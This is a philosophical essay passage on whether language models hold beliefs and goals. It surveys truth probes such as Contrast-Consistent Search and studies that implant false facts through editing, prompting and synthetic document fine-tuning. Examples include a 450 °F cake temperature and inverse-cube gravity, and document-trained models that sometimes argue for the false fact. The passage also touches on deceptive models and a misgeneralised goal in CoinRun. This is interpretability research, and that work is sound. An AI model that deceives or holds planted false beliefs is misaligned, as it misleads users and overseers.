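A chatbot can do some of what Brandom requires. If it says that Corley is west of Barton, a user can ask why, show it a map, and get it to retract the statement. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* still claims that a language model's "and" has no meaning. A model might follow the rules for "and" reliably, so this view implies that meaning requires something more than following the rules. That might be answerability for what one says. A traveller misdirected by a chatbot can complain to the company that runs it, but the chatbot itself has nothing to lose.

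Economists and decision theorists rely on people having something to lose when they measure belief. One method pays a person according to the confidence x that they announce in a claim. The payment, in dollars, is 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. For someone whose real confidence is q, the expected payment is

1 − q(1 − x)² − (1 − q)x²,

which is highest when x = q. A person who is 70 per cent confident expects 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it anyway.

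Initial training also rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities, but only to the next token, so it corrects the model against what people write, not against where Corley is. That correction stops once engineers fix the weights. So it seems right that current models don't bear responsibility for their claims as people do. This counts against saying that they make assertions in Brandom's sense. It doesn't show that their internal states lack content, because a state can mislead the rest of a system even if nobody holds that system responsible.

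### Representing something and taking it to be true

Commitment, as we have understood it, also involves taking something to be so, and a system could do that without an audience. Taking something to be so is more than representing it. Someone who says "If Corley is west of Barton, we should turn back" represents Corley as being west of Barton without saying or believing that it is. Similarly, a reader of fiction represents events without believing that they happened.

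Chalmers describes the difference in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Believing it, wanting it, supposing it and giving it a probability are different attitudes to the same proposition. He argues that interpretability needs to recover both the proposition and the attitude. If a model has active concepts for "kill" and "humans", it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, it matters whether the model treats it as a fact or as a goal.

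Some methods now recover whole propositions. Chalmers describes work from 2024 by Feng and colleagues, who probed language models that had read short texts about people and places. One probe identified the names, another identified the countries, and a third matched names to countries using a part of activation space in which linked items have matching values. Together, the probes could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But a text that states this proposition also gives the model a reason to accept it, so decoding the proposition doesn't show whether the model accepts it or only represents it. A test of attitude would also include texts such as "Suppose that Greg lives in Italy" and "Nobody believes that Greg lives in Italy", and look for a difference in the model's internal state between these kinds of text that was the same for every proposition.

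### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model outputs.

| Standard | What it requires | How a candidate could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
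| Coherence | The beliefs fit together across rewordings and logical combinations | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for different subjects | A direction that separates truths from falsehoods about cities fails for plants |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief in working out what to output | Marking "umbrellas keep people dry" as false doesn't affect its advice for a rainy day |

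Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why models succeed. The requirement applies to the decoding method as a whole, so a model can still have some false beliefs. They compare it to the rule, associated with Donald Davidson, that an interpreter must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most obvious things.

But accuracy alone can't identify belief. Researchers need test sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and on those sentences a state that tracks truth looks the same as one that tracks "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by most Westerners". Coherence, by contrast, can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer should accept that the number is either even or odd. Coherence isn't enough either, because the sentences that are true in a consistent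 novel are also coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model might record truths about cities in one way and truths about plants in another. That could make its beliefs hard to read, but it would be a poor reason to say that it had none. Use is closer to what we ordinarily mean by belief, but harder to test. A truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they use the same belief to produce opposite outputs. To predict how a change in belief will affect a model's output, a researcher therefore has to know the model's goal.

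Herrmann and Levinstein say their accuracy and use criteria correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. They consider Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, redundant because anything that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. This assumes we already know that the mark means "true". Suppose a model marks the common misconception that people use only ten per cent of their brains. The model has made an error if the mark means "true", but not if it means "widely believed". The same problem arose with the horse unit.

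### A truth probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's beliefs using coherence alone, with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search that doesn't require knowing the true answers. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then run the model on both versions and record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

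The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it for not favouring either answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

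Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news stories and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the same data. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time.

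When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model's activations therefore still carried the right answer in many cases where its output was wrong. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this gap between activations and output comes mainly from one model.

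The loss is the same for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1, so it can't be used to work out which label means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set. They also describe how conjunctions could be used instead, because "A and B" can't be true more often than A. But we would have to know that the word in the prompt means "and". If we swapped "true" with "false" and also read "and" as "or", everything would still fit, as it did with states P and Q.

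The loss also doesn't favour truth over other consistent features. A probe that gave "Yes" a probability of 1 for an arbitrary half of the questions and "No" a probability of 1 for the rest would have a loss of zero. The probe can't learn most such patterns, because it has to find a pattern as a direction in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that after researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", the method relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

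### Negation and directions of truth

In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on negated sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained one set of these probes in 2023 on labelled sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". On one set of common facts, adding negations reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

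A probe could fail this way by detecting which words go together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do even when the sentence contains "not". Such a probe would get every plain sentence right and every negated one wrong, so it would score 50 per cent on an even mixture. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that the method of Burns and colleagues was not robust when sentences contained negations. This is surprising, since the method's loss is designed to make the probe label one of the answers "Yes" and "No" true and the other false, but that evidently didn't make its labels consistent across sentences with and without "not".

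Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions that would separate true from false statements across more kinds of sentence. In one method, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the resulting direction sometimes differed even between plain and negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggested one possible explanation, that models represent the truth of each type of statement along a line but have no single feature for truth in general. They also found that probes worked better at later layers for sentences with more complicated logical structure. That would make sense if a model first assessed the parts of such a sentence separately and then combined the results. In that case, a probe on one layer would miss some of the model's beliefs.

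To test whether a model used the direction they had found, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether a statement was true, changed its activations along that direction, and checked its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein count a systematic drop in performance as evidence that the model was using the direction to represent truth. But changing a state that merely prepared the model to output the word "True" could have a similar effect. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example would be a better test, because advice about what to take on a rainy day depends on whether umbrellas keep people dry and doesn't have to include the words "true" or "false".

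### Implanting false facts

Researchers can try to give a model new beliefs instead of looking for ones it already has. Chalmers describes a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. If it had a general belief about where the tower was, we would expect it to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but it didn't.

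Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this kind of editing with two other methods. One was to describe the false fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 attempts to make it convincing. The other was synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They usually used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

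One fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, although the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. For most facts, models given the fact in the prompt or in training documents tended to apply it in tasks like these. Edited models applied it much less often.

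The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in a second model trained on documents. The least plausible facts held up less well. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

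Resistance to argument is an ambiguous sign of belief. By Brandom's standards, someone who can't answer a good objection to a claim loses their entitlement to it and ought to give it up. A model that abandons the 450 °F claim when shown that it leads to contradictions may never have believed it, or may have believed it and dropped it for a good reason. A model that keeps the claim might believe it deeply or might just reason poorly. The tests of cake recipes and oven budgets are easier to interpret because they show what the model assumes before anyone objects.

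Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of truth probe. They trained the first on true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the least plausible claims, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. This happened with both prompting and document training, although prompted models often stopped asserting the claims when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what is true according to the current text, which a model could represent without taking it to be true in general. Alternatively, the prompted models may have accepted the claims, but only weakly.

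The second probe had a harder task. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and also used 20 facts it already knew. They then looked for one direction that would separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and also work on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the model had learned them from documents, the probe missed all those about events after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

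A probe's success here doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues found that part of what the probe detected was linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model might have treated the claims as suppositions. But the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of those words. Including true facts taught the same way should have kept the probe from simply detecting generated text, though the documents about false facts might still have expressed more surprise than those about true ones.

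*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods. It trained a model on documents that followed from facts stated in a marked section of the prompt, to teach it to accept whatever appeared there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting belief was weaker than one learned directly from documents and didn't survive repeated objections. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a person's beliefs while asleep, from occurrent ones, such as a present judgement. In a network, dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. This distinction fits the result, since the weights held a general readiness to accept what the prompt stated, while the particular fact was present only in the activations.

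### What remains untested about goals

All these experiments concern belief-like states, which should match the world. Desire-like states, such as goals, lead a system to change the world to match them. Chalmers uses a thermostat to show that even a simple device can have something like both. It might represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. Suppose it turns on the heating whenever the reading is below the setting. Raising the reading by 15 degrees and lowering the setting by 15 degrees both turn the heating off, so we can't tell which state is which from the effect on the output. We can tell by warming the room, which changes the reading but not the setting.

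Truth probes are hard to extend to goals because labelling a goal requires already knowing what the model wants, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Researchers also can't assume that a model wants whatever training rewarded, since the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran past it. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard has no obvious counterpart for goals either, because a goal isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated factual beliefs, and say that future work may need to implant others, including normative beliefs.

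Chalmers suggests that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Implanting beliefs could therefore help reveal a system's goals. Suppose an agent in Barton always sets off to the east. It might be trying to reach Corley or just heading east. If researchers made the agent believe that Corley was to the west, and it wanted to reach Corley, it should now head west. But if the new belief were as patchy as the one about gravity, the agent might keep going east even if it wanted to reach Corley, because it was still relying on its old belief about where the town is.
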